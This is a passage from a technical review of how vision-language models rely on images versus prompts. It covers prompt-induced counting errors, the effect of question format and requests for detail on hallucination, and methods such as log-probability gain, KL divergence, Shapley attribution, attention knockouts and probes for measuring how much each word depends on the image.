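The neutral question partly supports this objection, because it shows that the model can read the count when nothing misleads it. The recovery after disabling a few heads also suggests that the correct count was still available inside the model. *Seeing but Not Believing* similarly found that, with ordinary questions, models often attended to the right part of the picture while giving a wrong answer. However, attention to a region doesn't show that the model read it correctly.

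The models in the study corrected the user more often when the count was small and the error was large, which suggests that they treated the prompt partly as evidence about the picture. A model that only followed instructions would accept the prompt's number as readily for three objects as for eight. The models also invented details that fit the number in the prompt. For a picture of two children, Janus-Pro described four, one in a plaid shirt and "the other three" in solid colors. For a picture of two wine glasses, Qwen2-VL described 52, arranged in 13 rows of four.

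To distinguish the explanations, the tester can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation: "Whatever I said earlier, how many cups can you see in the image?" If the model now answers "two", it could still read the image and had gone along with the request. If it answers "three", the result is ambiguous, because that number now also appears in the model's own description, which may influence the answer.

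The tester can remove that influence by asking before the model has described anything. A suitable prompt is "Someone told me to describe the three cups in this image. How many cups does the image actually show?" This prompt asks for the correct number, so following instructions no longer favors "three". If the model still answers "three" here but "two" to the neutral question, the false text has changed how it interprets the image. This doesn't show that the vision encoder failed, since the language model may have given the text more weight than the image.

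The follow-up needs its own control, because some models change a correct answer when a user questions it. The tester should ask the same follow-up question after a prompt with the true count. If the model also changes its answer from "two" in that case, the follow-up is making it change even correct answers, and a change from "three" to "two" is weaker evidence that it knew the right count.

The description follows the prompt whether the model was complying with it or was mistaken about the image, and a blind user who asks about "the three cups" receives the same false information either way. The likely remedy differs, however. If the model was only complying, adding "Correct anything in my request that doesn't match the image" to the prompt should remove most of the errors.

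### Question format

A prompt can influence the answer without containing any false information. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewrote open questions such as "What is the person wearing?" in yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in open form, then counted how often it failed in at least one of the other formats. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, the failure rate was more than 15% for Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V, all from 2025. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the SeedBench benchmark, the rate reached 38% on some kinds of task, and questions about counting and spatial relations were among the worst affected.

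These rates include some errors in the questions. GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions, and people who checked a sample found that 96.5% of the yes-or-no versions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice versions of open questions had correct answers. If the errors were independent, about 8.5% of the questions would have at least one faulty version, which is large compared with a 15% failure rate. Random variation between runs could also raise the rates. A fair comparison would also repeat the open question and count how often the model's answer changed.

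Fan and colleagues then examined attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B using attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the output. For open questions on GQA, 19% of the attention went to the part of the picture that contained the answer, compared with about 12% for yes-or-no questions and about 13% for multiple choice. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, attention to the relevant region dropped by roughly half. Changing the question had about three times as much effect as changing only the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No."

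Fan and colleagues tested whether the lower attention reduces accuracy, since a yes-or-no question might need less visual detail. They raised attention on the relevant region to its level under the open question, while keeping total attention on the image constant. On V*, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for yes-or-no questions and 2.9 points for multiple choice. On GQA, it rose by about 1.3 points for both. They call misplaced attention the principal cause of the inconsistency, but gains of one to three points leave most of it unexplained. The intervention also directs the model to the right part of the picture, which might improve answers to open questions too.

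People testing descriptions have reason to be careful with yes-or-no benchmarks, which may understate how much a model uses the picture when it writes freely. However, the open questions in this study had short answers, so the study doesn't measure attention during a full description.

#### Four questions about each picture

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* tried to control phrasing on a larger scale. It took 540 images and their original questions from 21 benchmarks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. Three drew on the original question or on simpler ones derived from the image. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, so that no existing text could shape the wording.

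All 11 models did worse on the new questions than on the originals, and every model did worst on the image-only questions. The table compares results for four of the six open-weight models that also answered without the images.

| Model | Original question, with image | Image-only question, with image | Original question, no image | Image-only question, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 69.3% | 42.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
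| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 50.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (2024) | 39.8% | 15.2% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (2025) | 49.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

Clues in the text can account for only a small part of the drop in scores, although the study treats the drop as a sign that models rely on the wording of the question. In the study's own test without images, models got only 5% to 9% of the original questions right, which suggests that the wording gave away few answers. Moving to the image-only questions lowered accuracy by 25 to 40 points with the picture but by only 2 to 5 points without it.

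Most of it probably comes from difficulty, because the new questions were not paraphrases with the same meaning and answer, which a test of phrasing requires. Claude rated the image-only questions 1.3 on average for similarity to the originals, on a five-point scale, and rated the new questions considerably harder. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the reference answers for the image-only questions, compared with 12–22% for the other new questions, so even the model that wrote the questions often got them wrong.

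The study also reports that open models scored 10% to 16% on the image-only questions. But Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, had the highest score of all at 42%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) at 35.9%. The results don't show a clear divide between open and proprietary models.

### Asking for more detail

A prompt that asks for more detail adds no false information, but it can lead the model to keep writing when the picture has nothing left to describe. An early sign of this came from the POPE study, where mPLUG-Owl wrote longer captions with a higher share of objects that were not in the image.

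Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself causes models to hallucinate more in longer free-form answers. Researchers often attribute the increase to small uncertainties that accumulate. Zheng and colleagues concluded from their experiments that longer answers rely more on context to stay coherent and seem complete. In one example, the first hallucination appeared earlier when they cropped the picture, and also when they added material to the prompt. If length alone were responsible, it should have appeared at about the same point. The result makes more sense if the model starts inventing things once it has described what it can see. The study used small models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

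To measure the effect, the tester can compare an ordinary request with a detailed one and look at the additional claims separately:

unsupported share of the additional claims = (u₂ − u₁) / (n₂ − n₁),

where n₁ and n₂ are the average numbers of claims in the ordinary and detailed descriptions, and u₁ and u₂ are the average numbers of unsupported ones. Suppose the ordinary descriptions contain 9 claims, of which 0.2 are unsupported, and the detailed ones contain 25, of which 2.6 are unsupported. The overall share of unsupported claims rises from about 2% to about 10%, but among the 16 additional claims it is 15%. A reader deciding whether to ask for more detail needs the last figure, along with the number of correct details that come with it.

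This comparison doesn't show whether the errors come from writing more or from the request itself. To find out, the tester can check only the first nine claims of each detailed description. If these are as accurate as the ordinary descriptions, the additional errors come later, as the model runs out of things to report. If they are less accurate, the request may have changed how the model describes the picture from the start, or it may have led the model to choose finer details, such as the material of a handle, which are harder to see. Comparing claims of the same type helps rule out the second explanation.

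The wording of the request can also affect the description. "List ten objects in this image" implies that there are ten, so for a picture of six objects it has the same effect as stating a false count. "Describe everything you can see, and stop when you have nothing more to add" asks for detail without requiring a set length. If unsupported claims are common under a fixed length but rare under the open request, the model was adding them to reach the required length. If they are common under both, the tester needs to find out which words in the description still depend on the picture.

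## Measuring how much each word depends on the image

A model's next-token probabilities show which words of a description depend on the picture. The tester scores a finished description in four steps:

1. Have the model describe the image, and save the description.
2. Give the model the image, the prompt and the saved description, and record the probability of each word given the words before it.
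3. Do the same without the image, keeping the prompt and the description unchanged.
4. Compare the two probabilities for each word.

The model writes nothing new in steps 2 and 3, so the two conditions always have the same text. For a word yₜ, with image tokens v and prompt x, the log-probability gain is

gain = log₂ p(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log₂ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The sentence "Two white cups stand on a wooden table" can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. If "white" has a probability of 0.90 with the image and 0.30 without it, the image makes the word three times as likely, a gain of about 1.58 bits. If "table" has a probability of 0.95 with the image and 0.90 without it, the gain is about 0.08 bits.

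A word's gain is the sum of the gains of its tokens, and the first token often accounts for most of it. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* that a model that has written "Peanut bu" can finish the phrase without using the image.

Removing the image by deleting its tokens changes the position numbers of all the text after them, which can itself alter the predictions. *Not All Tokens See Equally* therefore leaves the tokens in place and blocks the text from accessing them. The block has to cover the prompt as well as the description, or visual information will reach the description through the prompt.

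The same calculation works for prompts if the tester keeps the image and changes the prompt. Suppose the percentages for "three" in the cup example are the model's probabilities. With the leading prompt, "three" has a probability of 0.60 with image A, which shows two cups, and 0.80 without an image. The image gain is −0.42 bits, so the image made the wrong word less likely, but the model still wrote it. Changing the prompt from neutral to leading raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.60, a prompt gain of 3.9 bits. A claim with a negative image gain and a large prompt gain is probably prompt-driven.

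### Comparing whole distributions

The log-probability gain covers only the word in the description. Other measures compare the full next-token distributions, P with the image and Q without it:

- The KL divergence, which Zhang's Visual Sensitivity Index applies to a blurred region, is the average gain over all the words the model could have written, weighted by P.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½KL(P ‖ M) + ½KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q.
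- Visual information gain is H(Q) − H(P), the drop in the model's uncertainty, where H(P) = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w).

The next table applies them to three invented cases, the last from a description of the five-legged dog. In each case, one other word has the rest of the probability.

| Word | With image | Without image | Log-probability gain | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
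| "white" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| "table" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| "five" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

KL measures changes in the probabilities of the alternatives as well as the chosen word, but a few very high values can dominate an average. Jensen–Shannon avoids that problem because it can't exceed 1 bit. Neither measure can be negative, so neither shows whether the image made the chosen word more or less likely. Information gain is zero for "five" because the two probabilities swap, as in the blur example.

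Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *VIG*, equate information gain with the conditional mutual information that Ahmed and colleagues use for whole answers, here I(yₜ; v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). They argue that it can't be negative. That is true of mutual information, which is an average over all the images that might accompany the text. For a single image it can be false, because an unclear picture can leave the model less certain than its prior did, as *Not All Tokens See Equally* points out. KL averaged over images gives the same mutual information, so the two measures differ word by word but agree on average. Even this assumes that Q is the average of the model's predictions over all those images, and running the model without an image only approximates that. (Ma and colleagues' Visual Information Gain, which uses the log-odds of the correct answer, is a different measure with the same name.)

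The score is still useful for training. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025) with a reward for high information gain in its reasoning. The model averaged 64.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 62.9% after the same kind of training without that reward, and its responses were 23% shorter. They didn't test image descriptions.

Calculating KL exactly requires a sum over more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position. *Not All Tokens See Equally* and *PEAR* (2026) estimate it from the chosen token alone, as r − 1 − ln r, where r is the token's probability without the image divided by its probability with it. For "white" this gives 0.62 bits, about half the true value of 1.15. The alternative word would give 5.85 bits, and the model writes it a tenth of the time, so the estimate is correct on average. At temperature 0 the model never writes the alternative, so the estimate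 stays too low.

A ratio can also exaggerate tiny changes. A word whose probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.002 gains 3.3 bits but remains very unlikely. *VIGOR* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the plain difference between the probabilities to the log ratio. The method was tested on models that can fill in words in any order. When LLaDA-V (2025) filled in the words with the highest scores first, the share of its short captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 32.7% to 24.8%. For a finished description, reporting both probabilities next to the gain is simplest.

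### Three ways to misread a score

A true and visible detail can have a low score because the model would have expected it without the image. The table in the cup picture is in plain view, but "table" gains only 0.08 bits because cups usually stand on tables. In a caption that Favero and colleagues analyzed, "kitchen" was very likely even without the image because the earlier words implied one. A low score means that the text was enough to predict the word. Testing whether the model also used what it saw would take an edited picture, as with the red stop sign.

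A false detail can have a high score if the model misread something in the picture, as with the sugar bowl that looked like a third cup. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) traced one such error in LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023), which reported a snowboard because the picture contained a surfboard.

The model can copy later words from earlier ones. Suppose it counts three cups correctly, writes "Three cups stand on a table" and continues with "All three are white." The second "three" will have a gain near zero because the model can take it from its own text. The tester should therefore score each claim where it first appears. The tester can check whether the second "three" also depends on the image by changing the first "Three" to "Several" in both conditions and scoring the description again.

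### Which words depend on the image most

*Not All Tokens See Equally* scored the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) on math problems with diagrams. Most tokens depended very little on the image, and a few depended on it heavily. Numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives had higher KL on average than other words. Favero and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a single caption, where the image made the most difference to words for objects and attributes and the least to articles and punctuation. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence on one other caption and found that the first words of a sentence depended on the image more than later ones.

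Dependence also tends to fall as a description goes on. Favero and colleagues measured it in captions of everyday photographs by LLaVA (2023), using the Hellinger distance,

√(½ Σ (√P(w) − √Q(w))²),

which runs from 0 to 1. The distance fell along the captions while the number of absent objects rose. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, found a similar decline. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) found a sharp one in reasoning about college-level questions, even in models with extra reinforcement learning.

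Favero and colleagues describe this as the model gradually forgetting the image, though they accept that the decline is harmless if the text already contains everything relevant. Anand and colleagues emphasize the text, arguing that visual information passes into the words already written. When they removed the most important earlier words along with the image, the predictions stayed far from the originals to the end of the description. But those words also carry the topic and the grammar, so removing them would change the predictions even if they contained no information from the image. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* gives better evidence that visual information is copied into the text, since supplying an attribute as text made direct access to the image matter less.

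Some of the later errors seem to come from priors, because counteracting the priors reduces them. Favero and colleagues boosted words that the image made more likely, increasing the boost as the caption grew. This reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects in LLaVA-13B's captions by 25%. Anand and colleagues combined two corrections of this kind. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 57.0% to 39.5%, and the captions still mentioned about three-quarters of the objects in the pictures. For Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), the share fell from 33.2% to 26.9%.

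### Do low scores reveal hallucinations?

*Not All Tokens See Equally* found that in 5,000 captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, words for objects in the picture had higher average KL than words for hallucinated objects. Part of that difference may be due to position, since hallucinated objects tend to appear later in captions, where most words depend less on the image. Comparing objects at similar points in their captions would remove this effect. A difference in averages also doesn't show how well KL identifies individual errors.

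*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averaged information gain over each description that Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) wrote before answering a question, then grouped the descriptions by this score and compared the accuracy of the final answers. Accuracy rose with the score on all six benchmarks, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.94. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, accuracy was about 32% in the lowest group and 80% in the highest. Correlations between group averages are usually much higher than correlations between individual cases, so the score predicts accuracy less well for any one description than these figures suggest. Clear pictures with easy questions could also raise both the score and the accuracy.

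*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) compared models' internal states with and without the image. Correct and confident answers depended on the image more than incorrect and uncertain ones. The method also divides each token's Jensen–Shannon score by the total for the answer. These shares always add up to 1, so they can rank the words in an answer by how much they depend on the image, but can't show whether the whole answer depends on it.

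### Scoring a whole caption

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, add up the gains in a caption to get its Grounded Perplexity Gain:

Σ mₜ [log p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)],

where mₜ is 1 for content words and 0 for the rest. The probabilities come from a separate judge model, Qwen3.5-397B (2026). The study uses the score to choose captions for training image generators.

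Because the score is a total, a longer caption can score higher by making more claims. But the score stayed nearly flat as ordinary prose captions grew longer, since the extra words mostly elaborated on the same content. It rose when the captions listed new details, such as the position of each object, in labeled fields. A tester comparing an ordinary prompt with a request for more detail should report both the total and the gain per content word, because the request could raise the total while lowering the gain per word.

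The score measures how well a caption fits the image according to the judge, but not how the model produced the caption. A model that copied "three cups" from a prompt that happened to be right would score as well as one that counted the cups. A false claim should usually lower the score, unless the judge makes the same error about the image.

### Revealing the image region by region

Comparing a word's probability only with and without the full image can miss effects that cancel out. Chen, Guo and colleagues warn that the probability may rise as parts of the image appear and then fall as the rest appears. Suppose "snowboard" has a probability of 0.30 with no image, 0.80 when only the surfboard is visible, and 0.35 when the sea is visible too. The gain for the full image is only 0.22 bits, even though the surfboard had a large effect.

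Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into about 64 regions and reveals them one at a time. At each step it picks the region that does most to make the word likely when visible and unlikely when hidden. If pᵣ is the word's probability with the first r regions visible, then

influence score = Σ (pᵣ − lowest p at any step).

A word that doesn't depend on the image should keep about the same probability as regions are revealed and score near zero. But the search favors regions that raise the word's probability, so even a weakly dependent word may become somewhat more probable. Revealing the regions in random order would show how much of the score comes from the search. The score also grows with the number of regions, and partly revealed pictures are as unlike ordinary photographs as masked ones are.

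The method helps trace errors because the tester can remove the region it finds and see whether the answer changes. InternVL3.5-4B (2025) failed to recognize a spoon partly hidden by a fork, and removing the head of the fork corrected the answer. The main drawback is speed. Ordering 64 regions takes 2,080 runs of the model, and explaining one caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about seven minutes.

### Sharing credit between the image and the text

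Removing the image can also hide its influence when the prompt contains the same information. Suppose a picture shows three cups and the prompt also mentions three cups. The model writes "three" with a probability of 0.90 if it has either source or both, and 0.10 if it has neither. Removing only one source leaves the probability at 0.90, so neither source appears to matter.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The image raises the probability by 0.80 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.40. The prompt's mention of three cups also has a Shapley value of 0.40.

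Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, apply this to models that generate text, using a measure called MM-SHAP. It calculates the effect of each text token and image patch on each word of the output, rescales the effects so that all output words count equally, and averages them for each input. If Φ_T is the sum of the absolute averages for text and Φ_I the sum for the image, then

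text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I).

For short answers to questions about photographs, the text share was 87% for BakLLaVA (2023), 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral (2024), 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna (2024) and 85% for mPLUG-Owl3 (2024). Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these 7-billion-parameter models rely heavily on text. But the text includes the question, which a model needs in order to answer, so a high share doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture. The text share also rose on a version of the GQA questions with weaker language clues, where it should have fallen if it measured reliance on those clues. The measure can also miss the influence of an image patch that makes one word more likely and another less likely, because the two effects can average out to zero.

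When the models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 points, and it fell most when they reasoned step by step. A free-form description may therefore depend on the image more than a short answer does, although the study didn't test descriptions.

A second measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input contributes to a model's answer with how much it contributes to the model's explanation. Scores range from 1 for identical patterns to −1 for opposite ones. On multiple-choice questions about captions, the three older models generally scored below zero and mPLUG-Owl3 scored above zero. So when a tester asks "How do you know there are three cups?", the explanation may depend on the picture even if the original claim didn't.

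### When the provider hides the probabilities

All these methods need token probabilities, including EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues call a black-box method because it doesn't use the model's internal states. If a provider hides the probabilities, the tester can use an open-weight judge to calculate the Grounded Perplexity Gain of the finished description. This measures how well the description fits the image, but doesn't directly show how the provider's model produced it.

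Chen, Deng and colleagues also use a measure that needs no probabilities, Effective Detailness. Models list the details in the image and in the caption, and another step matches the two lists. If P is the share of the caption's details that match the image and R is the share of the image's details that the caption includes, the score is

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R),

which gives more weight to P. The two measures ranked types of caption in nearly the same order. But like CHAIR and POPE, Effective Detailness doesn't show what the description depends on.

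A tester can also estimate the probabilities by counting. If the provider lets the tester supply the start of the answer, the model can continue from "Two" 100 times with the image and 100 times without it. If "white" comes next 90 times with the image and 30 times without it, the difference is 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5. This doesn't work for rare words, because a word with a probability of 0.001 would probably never appear in 100 tries.

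If the tester can't supply the start of the answer, a fill-in-the-blank prompt is a rough substitute. However, the sentence then becomes part of the prompt and can give away the answer. For example, "Two ___ cups stand on a table" can test the color of the cups but not their number, which the sentence already states.

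## Tracing image and prompt information inside the model

When a model reports three cups in a picture of two, its output doesn't show where the error arose. The image tokens may not have distinguished two cups from three, or they may have distinguished them and the language model still wrote "three". A sharper picture could fix the first problem but not the second. To find out which occurred, the tester has to examine the vectors the model computes between receiving the picture and writing the answer, which outsiders can do only with an open-weight model.

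### Observing and intervening

| Method | What the tester does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Records how much weight the model gives each part of the picture | Where the model attends |
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on the model's vectors | What information the vectors contain |
| Attention knockout | Stops chosen tokens from drawing on the image tokens | Whether the model can do without that route |
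| State swapping | Copies vectors from a run on a different picture | Whether those vectors affect the answer |

Of these methods, only knockouts and swaps intervene in the model's computation. Attention maps and probes can show that information about the cups is present, as Zhang's encoder probe did for blur, but not that the answer depends on it.

An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A knockout sets the weights on the image tokens to zero, for chosen positions and layers, and rescales the others so that they still add up to 1. State swapping needs two pictures with different answers, such as images A (two cups) and B (three cups). If p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of "three" for the two pictures, and p(swap) is its probability after the tester copies vectors from the run on B into the run on A, then

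restoration score = [p(swap) − p(A)] / [p(B) − p(A)].

With 0.04 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.70 after the swap, the score is 0.75, so the copied vectors were enough to move the answer three-quarters of the way from A to B.

### Attending to the right place

*Seeing but Not Believing* used questions for which people had marked the part of the picture that contains the answer. The models' deeper layers attended much more to that part than to the rest of the picture, even when the models answered incorrectly. The study concludes that the models often perceived the evidence but failed to use it, although a model can attend to a region without reading it correctly.

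The study then darkened the parts of each picture that received little attention. On four benchmarks that mostly involve reading text in pictures, this raised the accuracy of eight open-weight models by 4 to 11 percentage points. Telling the models to attend to the evidence changed accuracy by less than one point. The gains show that the attention maps marked useful regions, but darkening the surroundings also makes a picture easier to read. For the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, the maps came from Qwen2.5-VL, so their gains aren't evidence of where those models attended.

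A high attention weight also doesn't show that the model used an image token. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed image tokens from LLaVA models and found that many tokens with high weights contributed nothing important to the text. Only some of the tokens covering the main object mattered.

### Blocking the image during a description

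Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, applied knockouts to free-form descriptions. They gave InternVL2-76B (2024) the prompt "describe the image" with each of 80 photographs, and compared the objects it described with and without a knockout. They measured the overlap with an F1 score, which would be 1 for identical lists. Inconsistent judging kept the score to about 0.8 even when the knockout made little difference.

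When they blocked the description's tokens from the image in every layer, the score was 0.4. The model still named the main objects, because the prompt's vectors already contained information from the image. But it left out details such as a bagel and a tube of toothpaste, and it described an officer's white cap as black.

When they instead blocked the prompt's tokens but let the description use the image, the score fell to zero. The model apologized repeatedly or wrote that it couldn't describe images. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt's vectors hold a compressed version of the picture that the model needs. The model may instead use these vectors to detect whether there is a picture, in which case blocking them triggers a refusal rather than removing the content of the description.

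### When direct access stops mattering

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* measured how much access to the image matters as an answer progresses, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025). It used knockout loss, which is accuracy with access to the image minus accuracy with that access blocked.

Blocking the image during the answer lowered the accuracy of step-by-step answers, by 24 to 28 points on one set of 50 synthetic scenes. It did not lower the accuracy of direct answers, as long as the question's tokens had been able to use the image. The instruction to reason was not enough to cause the loss, since no loss was observed when the model received the same instruction but had to answer immediately.

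A follow-up task helped show when the model no longer needs access to the image. Each scene has four quadrants, and the conversation first establishes which one contains, say, the only red triangle. The next question is how many blue objects are in that quadrant, so the model needs colors that haven't been mentioned yet. The researchers blocked access to the image either just before the model wrote the first of these colors or once it had written enough to determine the count.

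| Could the question's tokens use the image? | Loss when blocked before the colors | Loss when blocked after the colors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 points | 0.0 points |
| No | 29.0 points | 1.4 points |

A block might lower accuracy by disrupting the model, so the study also replaced the picture's stored vectors in every layer with those from an edited scene, in which the quadrant had a different number of blue objects. It kept the vectors for the text. The model gave the edited scene's count more often when the swap was made before it had written the colors, but the study observed no increase when the swap was made afterwards. Swapping in vectors from the same picture changed nothing. Recoloring an object in another quadrant lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

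These results are consistent with the model taking the colors from its own text once it has written them. However, the later block also comes closer to the end of the answer, when the model may already have determined the number. A separate comparison avoids this problem by changing the text before the question. Blocking the image had almost no effect on accuracy when the earlier reply stated the colors, but it lowered accuracy when a reply of the same length stated only the shapes.

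The written text doesn't account for everything. The study gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer and blocked the image from then on. The loss was 6 points if the question's tokens had been able to use the image and 14 points if they hadn't. With a different set of openings, the losses were 16 and 36 points. InternVL3-14B (2025) showed the same contrast between direct and step-by-step answers. However, the comparison before and after the colors covers only Qwen2.5-VL-32B and synthetic scenes.

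### Why zero loss doesn't prove the image unused

According to the study, zero loss in accuracy doesn't show that image information is absent or unused. Some answers may become wrong while others become right, leaving average accuracy the same. A small test can also miss a real effect. If none of 100 answers changes, the 95% interval for the true rate of change still extends to 3.6% (1 − 0.025^(1/100)). The information may also reach the answer by another route.

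Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such rerouting in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) for one-word answers and replaced the prompt's vectors with those from a run on a different picture. The answer could then follow either the replacement vectors or the original image tokens. The table shows how often it followed the replacement vectors.

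| Task | Synthetic shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 90% |

So the model normally names an object by reading the image tokens directly. But when the researchers blocked that route, the model used the prompt's vectors instead and kept its accuracy. The knockout alone would have suggested that direct access played no part. Salazar and colleagues conclude that knockouts can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does, and argue that this explains why earlier knockout studies disagreed about the route. The route can also depend on the prompt, since listing the possible answers made the model rely more on the prompt's vectors to name objects.

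The same caution applies to the direct answers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The lack of loss shows that the question's vectors were sufficient for counting, but the model may still use the image tokens when they are available. Swaps are better evidence of what the model normally uses, but they combine vectors from two different pictures, which never happens in ordinary use.

### How deep the image tokens are needed

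In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) let models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families process the image tokens up to a chosen layer, then deleted them all. One-word answers to multiple-choice questions became gradually less accurate as the deletion moved earlier. Captions were much more sensitive, changing sharply after early deletion and coming close to the originals only when the image tokens remained into the later layers.

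Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because a multiple-choice answer can be right by chance, while a caption was scored on its similarity to the original caption. A second experiment is more convincing because it scores final answers in both conditions. After early deletion, LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) did worse when they wrote a caption and reasoning before answering than when they answered immediately.

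Image vectors seem to change little after the early layers, though the text still depends on them in later layers. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the image vectors in a later layer with those from an earlier one, the captions kept almost the same meaning.

These results, the details lost in Kaduri and colleagues' descriptions, and the losses in step-by-step answers all indicate that longer outputs depend more on continued access to the image. How well a model scores on short-answer benchmarks when image tokens are missing is therefore a poor guide to how it writes descriptions.

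The studies disagree about how deep into the model the text needs access to the image. In InternVL2-76B, blocking the image after layer 40, about halfway through the model, hardly changed which objects the description mentioned. Giving the text access only in layers 20 to 40 worked about as well. Ghosh and colleagues found that captions needed the image tokens until deeper in the model. This may be because their similarity score covers the whole caption, whose details and wording can change even when the objects stay the same. The studies also used different models, and Ghosh and colleagues deleted image tokens instead of blocking attention to them.

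### Information that is readable midway but takes effect late

A probe can sometimes find the right count inside a model even when the model's answer is wrong. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* used 197 counterfactual pairs from VLMBias, such as a picture of an ostrich with two legs and an edited version with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones.

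The study trained a small classifier for each layer to read the count from the vector of the last prompt token. It then applied these classifiers to edited pictures for which the model had given the usual count. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at least one middle-layer classifier gave the true count a probability above 50%. Some of these results could be due to chance because the study checked many layers, although it counted only those where the classifier was over 90% accurate on other pictures.

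To see when this information affects the answer, the study compared how far the edit in each pair moved the classifier toward the new count with how far it moved the model's own output. In the 3B model's middle layers (12–23), an increase of one standard deviation in the classifier's shift went with an increase of 0.12 log-odds in the output's shift. In the last twelve layers, the figure was 0.88. The 7B model and LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) also showed a strong link only in later layers. Some of this link is unavoidable, because the output is computed from the last layer's vector.

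To test cause more directly, the researchers copied the last prompt token's vector from the 3B model's run on the edited picture into its run on the ordinary one. Copying it after layer 26 moved the log-odds toward the new count by 0.07, and copying it after layer 27 moved them by 0.22. Layer 27's attention step accounted for nearly all of the increase. At the final layer, the shift was 0.30, the edit's full average effect on the output. That multiplies the odds of the new count by only 1.35, so the edit had little effect on the answer.

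The study concludes that visual evidence is available midway through the model but shapes the output only in late layers, where the prior tends to override it. But earlier swaps may have had little effect because the image tokens still came from the ordinary picture, so later layers could draw on them again and restore the usual count. Swapping the image tokens as well would test this. Still, steering and disabling prompt-copying heads have each made small models follow pictures more often, which supports the view that models sometimes fail to use information they have.

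The finding that late layers matter doesn't necessarily conflict with Kaduri and colleagues' finding that middle layers do. Visual information may pass from the image to the text in the middle layers and determine the next word in later layers.

### Answers that survive blurring

The same study blurred the images in 12 benchmarks at seven increasing levels, until object outlines were indistinguishable. On average across the benchmarks, 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers stayed the same at every level, as did 29% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 48% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's. On RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Overall accuracy on RePOPE fell from 92.7% to 56.8%.

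The study treats the unchanged answers as evidence that benchmarks reward models for answers that don't depend on visual detail. For RePOPE, a simpler explanation is that the model defaults to "no" when it can't make out the image. By Neuhaus and Hein's label counts, "no" is correct for about 56.8% of the questions, excluding ambiguous ones. A model that answered "no" to everything under the strongest blur would therefore get exactly the accuracy the study reports. Its unchanged answers would be those that were already "no" before blurring, which make up about half of the total and are mostly correct. Lan and colleagues saw the same default to "no" with black pictures.

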